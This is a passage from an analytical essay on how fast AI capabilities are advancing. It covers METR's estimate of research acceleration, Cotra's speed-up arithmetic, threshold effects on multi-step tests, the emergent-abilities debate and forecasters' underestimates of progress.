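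METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November. The report on the results, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also warns that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models are weaker at tasks requiring judgment. Models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful.

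### Acceleration inside one company

According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR also estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's contribution to the research.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Epoch's public index gives only weak support. The best score rose about 18 points a year between October 2025 and June 2026, compared with 13 a year over the previous thirteen months. However, the October 2025 model was nearly two months behind the newer trend, so part of that increase was catching up.

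Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much AI must be helping researchers if METR is right. Capabilities depend on both computing power and better methods, so doubling overall progress through better methods alone requires those methods to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods in turn takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that these matter equally:

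speed of improvement in methods ∝ √(research work × computing power)

If computing power keeps growing as before, research work must speed up by the square of two to three, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten times because new ideas get harder to find, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. The result depends largely on the assumption that researchers' work and experiments matter equally. If researchers' work mattered more, a smaller speed-up would be enough.

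If METR's estimate is right, it describes a growth-rate change, which could matter more than a jump because, as Cotra argues, it could compound.

### Why a single test can jump

Scores on a single test can rise suddenly while general ability improves steadily. The following made-up example uses the formula for test questions, with *a* = 0.2 and difficulty = 140. A ten-step task counts as a success only if the model gets every step right.

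| Ability | Single steps completed | Ten-step tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 2% | 0% |
| 130 | 12% | 0% |
| 140 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 150 | 88% | 28% |
| 160 | 98% | 83% |
| 170 | 99.8% | 98% |

Every row represents the same gain in ability. At 160, scores on the single-step test are so close to the maximum that further improvement barely shows. The ten-step test is almost useless for tracking progress below 140, but its success rate then rises from almost nothing to 83 percent over the next two rows.

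The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported a more extreme case in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol had never compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network, but GPT-6 Astra did so in every completed run. Yet Lee puts the two models at 162 and 166 on Epoch's index, a difference of about three and a half months of progress at the recent rate.

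The simulated network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave GPT-6 Astra extra access at the start. If GPT-5.6 Sol did not have the same access, part of the difference between their results would come from the test, as in chess in 2008. A record of how far each earlier model got into the network would better show whether the underlying ability jumped. Whether or not it did, the change in outcome matters, because partial progress may be of little use to an attacker.

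Researchers had a similar dispute about "emergent abilities" in 2022 and 2023. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues used the term for abilities that larger models had and smaller ones lacked. On some arithmetic problems, scores stayed close to zero up to a certain model size, then rose sharply. Extrapolating the smaller models' scores would not have predicted the rise.

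Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the choice of metric. When they gave GPT-3 models partial credit for nearly correct sums, scores rose smoothly with model size. They also found that more than 92 percent of the supposed emergent abilities in a large collection of tests appeared under two metrics, neither of which gave partial credit.

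This argument explains many of the graphs, but the jumps still matter. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, so someone who needs correct sums gets little from a model until it makes almost no mistakes. This resembles the threshold effect in Atlantic flight, except that nobody knows in advance how good a model must be at each step. Emergent abilities are also jumps with model size, not with time, so an ability that appears suddenly as models get larger could still develop gradually over the years if developers increase size in small steps.

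### Forecasts and results

Most forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would improve. The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) and the general public made the largest errors. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

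Todd expected more progress than most people, but also guessed too low. He predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. By September they had reached 94 percent.

An error this large could come from a discontinuity or from underestimating a steady rate of progress. Suppose a forecaster expected Epoch's index to keep rising by 6 points a year, but it rose by 14 a year. After eighteen months the forecast would be 12 points too low. On the made-up single-step test, the forecast would be 59 percent for a model that actually scored 94 percent, even though there was no jump in ability.

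Repeating the forecast with newer data can distinguish the two explanations. If forecasters had only misjudged the rate, a trend fitted shortly before each release would predict the next model's score fairly well, whereas even that trend would miss a true discontinuity. Epoch's index mostly fits a misjudged rate, apart from the modest jump in late 2024. A forecaster who extended the faster growth visible by early 2025 would have come close to the best scores of 2026.

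Cotra's forecasts show how hard it is to recognise a faster rate in time. In January 2026 she predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, which was slightly above the long-run trend. By March she thought this forecast was much too conservative.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, revised its predictions for a similar reason in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). All the update's authors now think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers choose to slow down substantially. Previously, even the author who expected it soonest gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up one laboratory's research, so they were responding to a change in the rate of progress rather than to a single model far above trend.

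### Why ten years is the wrong threshold

AI Impacts' ten-year threshold works for ships and explosives, but hardly any advance in current AI could reach it. A time horizon that doubles every seven months would grow by a factor of about 145,000 in ten years. Starting from five hours, it would reach about 360 years of full-time work for one person, which METR could not measure.

Ten years of progress at the recent rate would add about 142 points on Epoch's index. The gap between LLaMA-7B, a small model from February 2023, and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, is only 67 points.

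Normal variation between models is a more useful threshold. In April 2026, Epoch's 90 percent range for the next record-setting model ran from about two and a half months behind the newer trend to four months ahead of it. GPT-5.5 Pro was just over one month ahead, well within that range, while a model six months ahead would have fallen outside it.
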